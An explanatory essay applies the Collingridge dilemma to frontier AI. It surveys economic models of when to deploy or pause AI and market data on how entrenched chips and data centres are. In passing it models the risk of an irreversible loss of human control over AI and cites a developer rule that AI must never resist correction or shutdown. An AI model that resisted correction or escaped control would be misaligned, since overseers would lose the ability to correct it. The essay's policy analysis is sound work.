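# Is frontier AI still early enough to steer? The Collingridge dilemma applied to AI today

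## The dilemma, and what "early" would mean for frontier AI

The Collingridge dilemma comes from the 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* by David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in England. He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that once people see the need, changing the technology has become expensive and slow. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) is among the recent works that quote the line and apply it to AI.

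The dilemma has two halves. The information problem is that nobody can know a technology's effects well until engineers have developed it and many people use it. The power problem is that by then the technology is entrenched, so controlling or changing it is expensive and slow. Collingridge's example was the motor car. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts that in 1908 changing the design and use of cars would have been easy, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later the harms were easy to measure, but roads, refineries and whole suburbs were built around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

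*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) reproduces Collingridge's fuller statement of the dilemma, which is more careful than the popular version. Early on, he says, people cannot know enough about the harms "to warrant controlling" the technology's development. They may suspect a harm, and even name it correctly, but still lack the evidence to justify restricting something useful. Late control is usually "costly and slow", to varying degrees, though Collingridge thought it was sometimes impossible.

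Both halves of the dilemma are easy to recognise in AI policy. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the information problem policymakers face: the key risks are "poorly understood and speculative", so rules written now may be premature. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. The law professor Shen Wei argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* that AI makes the dilemma worse, because it develops in quick iterations, its inner workings are opaque and it spreads across many sectors at once. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) uses Collingridge to help with the question of when to act. None of this settles whether AI in late 2026 is at the early stage, as in the 1908 example, or the late one, and people disagree about that.

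### What is supposed to be early

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, such as chatbots and software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) excludes self-driving cars, robots and drones from its proposals, and discussions of frontier AI usually have roughly the same scope.

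A model at the frontier this year will be ordinary in a year or two, so it matters whether "the technology" means one model or the whole line of models. Croy saw this difficulty long before such models existed. Collingridge treated the car of 1908 as new, but it is unclear whether the electric car of 1990 was also new, since people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone could in 1908. Croy complains that Collingridge gives no guidance for telling when a technology counts as new.

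For AI, the natural unit is the capability generation, a set of models released close together that can do things their predecessors could not. The boundaries between generations are blurry because a system can also become more capable without a new base model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) distinguishes three ways this happens. Developers can let a finished model compute for longer on each task (inference gain). They can improve it after training, for instance with scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it plan and use tools (systems gain). Or they can equip it with assets that most users cannot get (asset gain). A model may therefore be able to do more in December than when its developer tested it in the spring, and a government that looks only at its release will miss the difference.

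Entrenchment is the build-up of investment, dependence, interests and complementary technology that raises the cost of changing or stopping a technology. In Croy's account of Collingridge the mechanism is interdependence: changing one mature technology requires changing many others. With AI, it helps to ask about this one layer at a time. The industry has roughly five layers:

- chips
- data centres and their power supply
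- cloud and distribution platforms
- models
- applications and their users

The answer need not be the same for each. A developer can replace a model within months, but a data centre and its grid connection stay in place for many years. Even when models compete briskly, the market can depend on a few companies for computing. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* estimates that three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and warns that the whole ecosystem could become entrenched around a few incumbents.

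### Two conditions in one word

A technology is "early" when people know little about its effects and can still change it easily. Collingridge's book, as quoted by Croy, gives two requirements for avoiding harm: people must know that the technology has or will have harmful effects, and it must be possible to change it.

Croy also noticed that Collingridge never sets out his dilemma as a formal argument, so he supplied one. A technology is either young, and control fails because nobody knows what to change, or mature, and control fails because change is expensive, difficult and slow. The argument is valid, but it works only if knowledge and the difficulty of change rise together, and nothing guarantees that they do. Croy therefore rejects the either-or. He argues that for many technologies, people can make moderately reliable predictions well before it is too late to act on those predictions.

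Once the two conditions come apart there are four combinations, and each should leave different traces.

| Combination | What would place AI there |
|---|---|
| Unknown and changeable | Models in use do things that nobody anticipated, and developers or governments can still alter or withdraw them at little loss. |
| Known and changeable | Researchers agree on a harm and its cause, and a fix or a rule removes it across the industry within months. |
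| Known and entrenched | Researchers agree on a harm and its cause, but attempts to remove it fail or drag on for years because firms, users and suppliers depend on what causes it. |
| Unknown and entrenched | Unanticipated effects keep appearing in systems that people already depend on, and altering or withdrawing those systems brings heavy losses. |

In Collingridge's dilemma, a technology moves from the first row to the third. It ends up in the second row if people learn about it faster than they come to depend on it, and in the fourth if dependence grows faster than learning. The fourth row is worse than the case Collingridge described, since his motorists at least gained knowledge as they lost freedom of action.

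The observations are harder to make than the table suggests. People find surprises only where they look, so a year with few surprises may mean that effects are well understood or that few people checked. The difficulty of change is even harder to judge, because it becomes clear only when somebody tries. If no government has ever ordered a widely used model off the market, the lack of withdrawals is little evidence of whether withdrawal is possible. Estimates from the companies that would have to pay for the change also deserve some suspicion. One also has to specify the effect and the layer. AI could easily be in the second row for one harm, such as a chatbot's bad advice on a particular subject, and in the fourth for another, such as the effect of years of daily use on a profession's skills.

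Laws also have an early period, when they are still easy to change, and it may not coincide with the technology's. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024) notes that foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, took off while the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, which is the only reason legislators could include them. Had the models arrived after enactment, the law might have been largely ineffective for them. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, warns that the Act will be difficult to amend and may commit institutions to a path that does not match how AI develops. Governments that regulate a technology early can therefore end up with rules that are hard to adapt as it changes.

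### Four answers

In *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) hold that AI is already entrenched, since it is in use everywhere and there is no practical way to reverse its adoption. They add that strict regulation now would mainly hinder the better uses, such as scientific research, without eliminating the wasteful and malicious ones.

A rival view is that each new generation of capabilities brings another chance to steer AI, since developers train, test and release every new model and governments can set conditions each time. This view depends mainly on fast turnover. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* estimates that a capability that is expensive today should be about ten times cheaper, and within reach of more people, in roughly twelve months.

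OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defends iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited use of a new model by OpenAI's own staff exposed failures its tests had missed, and that the company dealt with them before widening access.

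The philosopher Michael Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that both problems can occur at once, because findings go out of date as models change, while fast adoption makes systems more likely to become entrenched before anyone has examined them properly. Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, say more flatly that by the time anyone formally identifies a failure, the models have gone through several generations and the weakness is embedded in infrastructure.

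In the table, Klowden and Tao put AI in one of the two entrenched rows, probably the third, since they think they know enough about good and bad uses to say which ones strict rules would affect. On the reopening view, AI returns to the first row every year or so. Iterative deployment is a way to reach the second. Klenk and Amin et al. fear the fourth, though Klenk describes it as likely, and Amin et al. assert it in their introduction without measuring it. The Centre for Future Generations doesn't fit any row exactly, because it describes the window as narrowing fast, which implies that it is still open.

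Klowden and Tao could accept all of the reopening view's claims about models, but they would ask how much survives when one model replaces another. If the data centres, contracts and working habits all carry over, a new generation is a chance to change the model and little else. The yearly fall in cost behind the turnover figure gives regulators a new frontier to work on, but it also makes last year's frontier capabilities available to many more people, and according to the same 2025 framework, a state will find the practices of smaller developers hard to see.

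The disagreement between OpenAI and Klenk depends on how long lessons from one AI system remain useful for later ones. OpenAI's case assumes that AI develops continuously. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden break, but now sees a series of gradually more useful systems, each of which can teach developers how to make the next one safe. If that is right, knowledge accumulates, but if each generation fails in ways the last did not, knowledge goes out of date about as fast as people gather it, and Klenk's worry stands. OpenAI's own experience gives some support to each side. Writing about its first two years of offering outside developers access to its models, the company said that deployment had taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have,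 and that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. This is good evidence that people learn from use, but it is also evidence that careful people had worried about the wrong things beforehand.

OpenAI does not claim that the information problem has gone away either. Its 2026 account says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so monitoring and the ability to pause must accompany release. But a developer has to put a model into use to learn from that use, and wide use creates dependence. OpenAI's example avoids this tension because the model was running inside the company, in limited and monitored conditions, so OpenAI could learn from it before any customer relied on it.

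### One product, one firm, a whole industry

Much of the disagreement is about what people would be changing. In its pause, OpenAI stopped internal access to a single model, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Change was plainly feasible for one product before public release, but the episode gives very little evidence of how feasible it would be to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built into their work.

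A firm's conduct is a larger object: how much it tests, how fast it releases, whom it lets in to check. Firms can and do alter this. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) mentions a code of conduct that Microsoft AI has published for its own models, with a rule that AI must never resist correction or shutdown. The same work reports that leading developers have publicly called the pace too fast, while adding that no single company is able to slow down by itself. If they are right, each firm could change course tomorrow at a price, and the industry would carry on much as before. (They are also describing a constraint that excuses them, which is a reason to want evidence beyond their word.)

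The AI Now Institute is a critic of concentrated power in technology. Its *Artificial Power* (2025) dismisses the question of whether ChatGPT is useful and asks whether OpenAI's power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. It finds clear path dependence in the pursuit of ever-larger models, meaning that early choices have made the alternatives harder to adopt. Yet it also calls the industry's power inflated and contingent, and insists that alternatives remain possible and entrenchment is still worth fighting.

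Klowden and Tao's genie is AI as a whole, while OpenAI's evidence comes from one model inside the company, so both could be right. An example involving one model doesn't refute a claim about AI as a whole, nor does the scale of the data centres prove that nobody can recall a faulty model.

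## What economic models say about when to act

Economists have built models that quantify both conditions, knowledge and ease of change, to work out whether to deploy a technology now or wait. A formal model states all its premises. Anyone who accepts them has to accept the result, and a reader can change one premise at a time to see which of them drives it. But the mathematics can't establish whether the premises hold for frontier AI. Two economists can both reason correctly and still recommend opposite policies if one assumes that people learn about harms through use and the other assumes that they learn as time passes.

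### Option value

The basic idea is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when nobody yet knows how much preserving it will be worth. Development is permanent, whereas a preserved wilderness can still be developed later. So even a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk should add something to the value of preserving, because new information is useful only to someone who can still act on it. Arrow and Fisher called this extra amount quasi-option value, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, called it option value.

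The 1974 result applies to simple choices, where a project is all or nothing or its benefits are proportional to its size. Economists have found exceptions for more complicated choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the case for holding back applies more generally than most economists recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption today for consumption later.

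The older theory also doesn't account for what people learn by using a technology, which matters for AI. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, credits the two 1974 contributions with opening up the study of postponed decisions. In his own treatment, information arrives with time. He notes that human activity can affect how much information arrives, and leaves that for later. OpenAI, however, argues for iterative deployment on the grounds that use produces the information. A theory of when to deploy AI therefore needs to include both learning by doing, which means finding out about harms by using the technology, and learning by waiting, which means finding out about them through research and the passage of time without using it more.

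### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A technology can be used for two periods, and each period brings a benefit of 10. There is a 0.3 probability that the technology is harmful, in which case each period of use also does 30 in harm, so one period of use is worth 10 − 0.3 × 30 = 1 on average. One period of use also reveals whether the technology is harmful, and a benefit next period counts as much as one today.

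Deploying now is worth 1 in the first period. If withdrawal is free, people keep the technology in the second period if it is harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and drop it if it is harmful. The total is 8. If nobody can withdraw the technology, people still learn whether it is harmful but cannot act on it, so the second period is also worth only 1 and the total is 2.

Waiting yields nothing in the first period. If researchers learn in the meantime whether the technology is harmful, people deploy it only if it is harmless, and the second period is worth 7. If researchers learn nothing, people face the same gamble one period later, and waiting is worth 1.

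| Choice in the first period | Value over both periods |
|---|---|
| Deploy, with free withdrawal | 8 |
| Deploy, with withdrawal at a cost of c (up to 20) | 8 − 0.3c |
| Deploy, with no way back | 2 |
| Deploy at one-tenth scale, with withdrawal costing 20 × scale | 6.5 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 7 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 1 |

Someone who ignored the possibility of learning would value waiting at 1 and irreversible deployment at 2, and so would deploy. Expecting the wait to be informative would raise the value of waiting to 7, making it better to hold off. The increase of 6 is the option value, which equals a 0.3 chance of avoiding a net loss of 20.

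In practice, withdrawing a technology is usually possible but costly. If withdrawal costs c, people pay it only when the technology proves harmful, so deploying is worth 8 − 0.3c. (Above c = 20, they would rather put up with the harm for the remaining period.) Waiting that reveals whether the technology is harmful is the better choice once c exceeds about 3.3, only a third of what the technology yields in a period. But if waiting reveals nothing, deploying is better at any withdrawal cost, since even irreversible deployment is worth more than an uninformative delay.

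A trial can avoid much of this trade-off. Suppose withdrawal costs 20 at full scale and proportionally less for smaller launches. Deploying at one-tenth scale is then worth 0.1 in the first period. The second period is worth 7 on average if people expand a harmless technology to full scale, minus 0.6 for the 0.3 chance of having to withdraw a harmful one at a cost of 2. The total is 6.5, compared with 2 for a full launch with the same withdrawal cost. This is close to the value of informative waiting and doesn't depend on finding the answer in a laboratory, but it does require a small trial to be as revealing as a full launch.

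The probability of harm matters as much as the cost of withdrawal. If that probability is p, deploying beats informative waiting when 10 > p(30 + c). With p at 0.1, this is true even at c = 20, so deploying at once is better although there is no useful way back. Two people who agree about the benefits, the size of the harm and the cost of withdrawal can therefore disagree about waiting because one puts the probability at 0.1 and the other at 0.3.

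### When time does the teaching

The best-known model of this kind for AI is in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023; published in a journal in 2024). Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and they keep suffering damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will. Their confidence grows at the same rate however many sectors have adopted the technology, so they learn only by waiting.

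A planner acting for society should switch a sector to the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − G)].

This is their condition when the new technology suits every sector equally well. N and O are the sector's output with the new and the old technology, which improve at rates G and g respectively. The left side is today's gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that the new technology is the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector would then be unable to switch back. The bracket is what a sector that can't switch back loses from then on. This loss is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (δ times N) exceeds what the new technology still produces. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate turns a growing yearly loss into a present value.

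Adoption is gradual under this rule. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt the new technology first, and the others follow as years pass without a disaster. If the new technology improves fast enough compared with the old, adoption eventually accelerates.

More surprisingly, slower adoption can be better when a technology improves faster. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, because damage grows with the technology's power. It also puts more of the benefits far in the future, so waiting a few years forgoes only a small part of them. Acemoglu and Lensman work out a case in which the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, and a sector has an even chance of being trapped. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's growth rate is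 0.6 percentage points above the old one's, and almost 60 years if it is 1.8 points above.

Solving the condition with those numbers also shows that the first sectors should switch to the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one. Faster improvement makes the new technology worth adopting sooner where it can do little damage, but delays the switch where it can do a lot. Adoption is slow mostly because of the assumed rate of learning, which lowers the probability of a disaster only from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without one.

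These figures aren't a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about their parameter values, and add that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation prevented misuse. The result about growth also depends on damage rising in step with the technology's power. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where a more capable tool does more harm, but less plausible for harms such as those from people trusting a mediocre system too much.

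Their model also shows how companies' choices can differ from what is good for society. A firm that bears only part of the damage switches to the new technology too early. Firms can even adopt it in the wrong order, if the sectors with the most to gain privately do the most harm to everyone else. Their example is AI disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage its firms ignore would correct this, but a government would have to know a great deal to set it. A cruder alternative is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe, and allow it elsewhere.

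### When use does the teaching

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes one premise by assuming that nobody can learn that AI is harmful without using it. The model has two periods, like the worked example, and the planner chooses the scale of adoption in the first, from 0 to 1. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in that period equals the scale of adoption, so adoption at half scale has a 50% chance of exposing it.

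When adoption is reversible, the best choice is all or nothing. The planner should adopt fully if the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where b is the benefit per period, d the damage, and δ now stands for the weight the planner gives to the second period. With the worked example's numbers and equal weight on both periods, the cutoff is 0.5. At a probability just under that, the first period loses almost 5 on average, and full adoption is still worthwhile because of what it reveals. Without any learning, the planner would stop adopting at a probability of one third.

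When adoption is irreversible, the best first-period scale is often somewhere in the middle:

½ + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b)),

with μ again the probability of harm. (Both formulas follow from the payoffs in Gans's manuscript of January 2024, whose printed versions contain slips in the algebra.) In the worked example this comes to about 0.58 of full scale, worth 3.0. The one-tenth trial does badly here. It was worth 6.5 when a small trial revealed everything, but if it misses a real harm nine times in ten, it is worth only about 1.6, less than launching at full scale with no way back. The case for small trials therefore depends heavily on how much a small trial can detect.

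Because of irreversibility, a planner who thinks AI is probably worth having, and would adopt it fully if there were nothing to learn, should adopt it only partly. A mildly pessimistic planner who would otherwise adopt none should still adopt some. In the worked example, with a 0.35 probability of harm, using AI loses money on average in each period, but adopting it at a little under half scale is worth about 1, compared with 0 for never adopting.

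When Gans puts the other kind of learning, which he calls lab learning, into his own model, gaining information is no longer a reason to adopt early. If adoption is reversible, learning doesn't affect how much AI to adopt in the first period. If it is irreversible, learning favours delay, as Acemoglu and Lensman found. So the two papers conflict mainly over where information comes from, which can differ from one harm to the next. Gans suggests that laboratories work well for testing things that behave the same way in the world, such as drugs or building materials, but much less well when people adapt. For example, a test showing that a chatbot writes good essays can't show what happens to students' motivation once they all have one.

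His case for speed also covers a limited range of harms, namely lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, which a society can notice, survive and respond to. Learning by doing doesn't help if the first clear evidence of a danger would be a catastrophe, because there may be nobody able to use the lesson. His model also assumes that full adoption reveals any harm within one period. If a harm took ten years to appear, the planner would have ten years of adoption and little information, which is the situation Klenk worries about.

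### Limiting the speed

People learn about most AI systems both as the systems are scaled up and as time passes. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, February 2026, revised June 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm may learn more than the regulator does, and it gives more weight to the gains than society does, or less to the harms.

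The two kinds of learning can interact. Some side effects become visible only when many people have used a technology for a long time. In that case, a short trial with many users and a long trial with few can both look reassuring, and the problem may not show up even when their results are combined.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, which is the sequence of levels ℓ₁ ≤ ℓ₂ ≤ … that maximises the expected sum of society's discounted payoffs, given what the regulator will know at each point. Each period's level becomes the firm's cap for that period. Below the cap, the firm pays nothing and can do as it likes, but it may not exceed the cap. When the regulator learns something, it adjusts the later caps.

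They prove that no tax, subsidy or quota gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm might learn and however far its interests diverge from society's in the assumed direction. A firm that is too keen to expand will sometimes stop short of its cap because it has learned something bad or wants to wait for news. Society is more cautious than the firm, so it has at least as much reason to want the firm to stop there. The regulator therefore shouldn't interfere below the cap, where the firm's private knowledge is useful, and needs to be strict only at the cap. They also show that, if the number of possible technology levels is finite, then of the rules with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would still want to keep later.

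Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), models only learning by doing and arrives at a fixed fee with a hard limit on development. In that model, a simple tax on each unit of development can fail because the firm may stay just hopeful enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Without a hard limit, there is no bound on how bad the outcome can be.

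None of this shows that frontier AI needs a tight limit today, because the regulator's preferred path could be so steep that no company would reach the cap. Looking back, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training more powerful models "seems premature", since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would enforce them. They also assume that scaling up is irreversible, so their theorem is not evidence that it is.

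### Waiting that makes AI safer

Waiting can give people time to make a technology less dangerous, as well as show them whether it is dangerous. Suppose that in the worked example waiting reveals nothing, but a period of safety work lowers the possible harm from 30 to some smaller number D, and nobody can add the improvement to a system already in use. Waiting is then worth 10 − 0.3D, which is better than irreversible deployment if D is below about 26.7. The safety work therefore needs to reduce the possible harm by only about a ninth.

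Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes a detailed model of this second benefit. A laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, building stronger models and safety research. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its rate per month, the hazard, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of advance] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, h(F), is the danger of running a model of that capability for a month. The second is the danger of moving to a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion.

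The equation implies that going slower can be harmful. A slower laboratory takes the same steps upward but spends longer at each level, so if its safety research achieves nothing, it runs the first kind of risk for longer. In Gan's scenario, if safety research is useless, guaranteeing minimum shares of computing to customers and safety research slows capability research and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Under the same condition, an early one-year pause lowers the probability by 4.7 points, because the laboratory's stock of computing keeps growing during the pause and it later passes more quickly through the more dangerous levels. This result assumes that moving faster through those levels adds no danger of its own.

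Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a maximum delay of 12 months, so that a rival doesn't overtake. In the scenario, running the final model without protection is about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the laboratory needs a stock of knowledge of ln 57, or about 4.05. It gains at most 0.236 a month if it spends all its computing on safety research, so it needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30, because development takes 18 at full speed and the regulator allows 12 more. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can satisfy both limits.

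A policy that does keep them needs a productivity of 0.69. Under this policy, the laboratory spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path a year late while still putting all its spare computing into safety. At that productivity the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

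The best time for a pause depends on whether safety knowledge lasts, which OpenAI and Klenk disagree about. If what researchers learn from today's models still applies to much stronger ones, it is best to pause at the start. In Gan's scenario, pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If half of the knowledge stops applying by the end of development, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, it is better to wait about nine months before pausing.

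The scenario's main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and some are far from consensus. For one input, the scenario uses 75 percent, while surveys of AI researchers have produced median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reports that a lower figure reduces the hazard and the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same, but it would change how much anyone should pay for the protection. The model also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that outside assessors can measure the hazard. The algebra and code are also very new. Gan produced them with help from Anthropic's model Claude and says he checked them.

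### What somebody would have to measure

All of these arguments about adoption involve the cost of reversal, which the economists assume rather than measure. Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector an even chance of being trapped, Gans works out the two extremes, and Koh and Sanguanmoo rule out reversal. The relevant cost is the one at the time people discover the harm, which may be much higher than on launch day. In the worked example, a company that expected withdrawal to cost 2 would value deployment at 7.4 and go ahead. If customers had become so dependent by the end of the first period that withdrawal cost 10, deployment would have been worth only 5, and informative waiting would have been better. Actual withdrawals of AI systems are the most direct evidence on this cost.

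The speed of learning needs at least two measurements, one for each route. For learning by doing, it is how likely a given amount of use is to expose an existing harm. For learning by waiting, it is how much researchers find out in a year without wider use and, for Gan's purposes, how much protection they build. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. What regulators have learned from deployed systems is relevant to the first route, but estimating a detection rate requires knowing how long each harm existed before anyone noticed it, as well as how many harms were discovered.

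The adoption models treat a technology as either harmful or harmless and have people gradually discover which. They mostly leave out the possibility, which Klenk fears, that findings about frontier AI go out of date as AI models change. If that happens, confidence should build up more slowly than it does in the adoption models. Gan allows for something similar by letting safety knowledge lose value as AI models improve, but the rate of loss is another number he has to assume.

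Finally, we need to know who bears the harm. Suppose the company in the worked example pays for only a third of the damage, so that a harmful technology costs it 10 per period and leaves it breaking even. Deploying at once with no way back is then worth 14 to the company but only 2 to society, while informative waiting is worth 7 to both. The company will deploy, and if withdrawal costs it anything, it won't withdraw the technology after learning that it is harmful.

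## What market data show about entrenchment, layer by layer

The economists had to assume a cost of reversal because no company publishes one. Company accounts and usage data give some idea of it by showing how few firms supply each layer of the industry, how long those firms and their customers are committed, and roughly what they would lose by changing course.

Even if a business can replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon, it may be unable to manage without any model. Most market data are about switching between models, whereas the power problem is mainly about stopping their use or changing what every supplier does.

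### Chips

Nvidia is the largest seller of the processors that train and run AI models. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A company can keep a margin like that only while its customers have few good substitutes or cannot get enough of them. Buying is also concentrated, with 56 percent of Nvidia's data-centre sales going to the hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the biggest clouds.

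Substitutes for Nvidia's chips exist, but some of the most important come from those same cloud companies. Google sells systems built on its own chips. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic named Amazon's cloud division as its main training partner, an arrangement that involves using Amazon's chips. Amazon has also invested $8 billion in Anthropic. So a frontier developer can move at least some of its work away from Nvidia, but doing so may make it more dependent on a cloud company.

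Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers more than tripled in six months, from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October. The company attributes the latest rise mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. It expects to pay about 70 percent of the total by the end of January 2028. If customers stopped buying tomorrow, Nvidia would still have these obligations, but they would mostly fall due over a year or two rather than decades.

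Even the hardware turns over quickly, though here one Nvidia platform replaced another. Vera Rubin, the newest, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and Tom's Hardware reports that hyperscalers had it running in about a month, half the time its predecessor took.

Concentration can also help a government, because it has fewer companies to regulate. American export rules forbid the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, but LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) points out that the rules do not stop those companies from using such chips remotely. Restricting who can own the chips therefore only partly restricts who can use them.

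### Data centres and power

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together plan $720–740 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets) in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) breaks this down into about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. In January the planned total was around $640 billion. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, for example, $51 billion went to its cloud division, and even that division does much more than run AI models.

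The companies have promised far more than they have spent. At the end of September, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together that is more than five times its planned capital spending for the year. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) put the company's purchase commitments and other contractual obligations at $811 billion three months earlier. Alphabet describes these agreements as multiyear contracts for computing capacity, inventory, leases and energy. Meta has a one-fifth share in two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which should cost $41 billion, and will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. A company that changes its plans won't necessarily lose all the money it has committed, since it may be able to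 resell capacity or negotiate its way out of a contract, though the other party will want something in return.

These companies are also finding it harder to pay for construction from their own earnings. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The four and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies' capital spending could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. Borrowing adds bondholders to the people who lose money if data centres stand empty.

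Investors could also slow construction. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reported that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October, after its advertising growth slowed while its spending plans stayed the same. But all four companies kept their plans more or less unchanged. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

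A data centre also gives its neighbours a financial stake in keeping it open. In Columbia County, Georgia, officials are close to an agreement on a project worth at least $17 billion, with up to 33 buildings and Google as the only tenant. *Alphabet Aktie*, a December 2026 article on a German investors' site, reports that the county expects about $40 million a year for seven years and plans to use it to lower homeowners' property taxes. Once residents have had the tax cut, closing the site would cost them money. But the county has also imposed noise limits, a minimum distance of 150 metres from homes, a requirement for closed cooling circuits and a duty to dismantle the buildings. It could demand all this easily because nobody had built anything yet. So even in the slowest layer, officials can shape each new site before it is built.

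### What it costs to leave the machines idle

In an invented example, a company spends $60 billion on chips that last five years and $40 billion on buildings and power equipment that last twenty. Spreading each cost evenly over the asset's life gives $12 billion a year for the chips and $2 billion for the rest. If everything stands unused for a year, the company loses $14 billion worth of service it has already paid for.

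Alphabet reports similar figures. About 65 percent of its investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went into servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35 percent went into data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. On that basis, $100 billion of idle investment would lose between $11.7 billion and $15.8 billion in value a year, depending mostly on how long the buildings last. For the roughly $200 billion that Alphabet plans to spend in 2026, the loss would be $23–32 billion a year. Its net profit in the third quarter was $26.2 billion, the Israeli news site ynet reported in October 2026. Leaving a year's investment idle for a year would therefore cost Alphabet about one quarter's profit, a painful loss but one it could absorb.

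This rough measure leaves out interest, power the company must pay for even if it doesn't use it, and the profit it hoped to make. But idle chips save electricity, and capacity that nobody needed was already worth less than its price. Most policies wouldn't idle everything. If a government stopped the training of stronger models, developers could use the same chips to serve customers with the models they already have.

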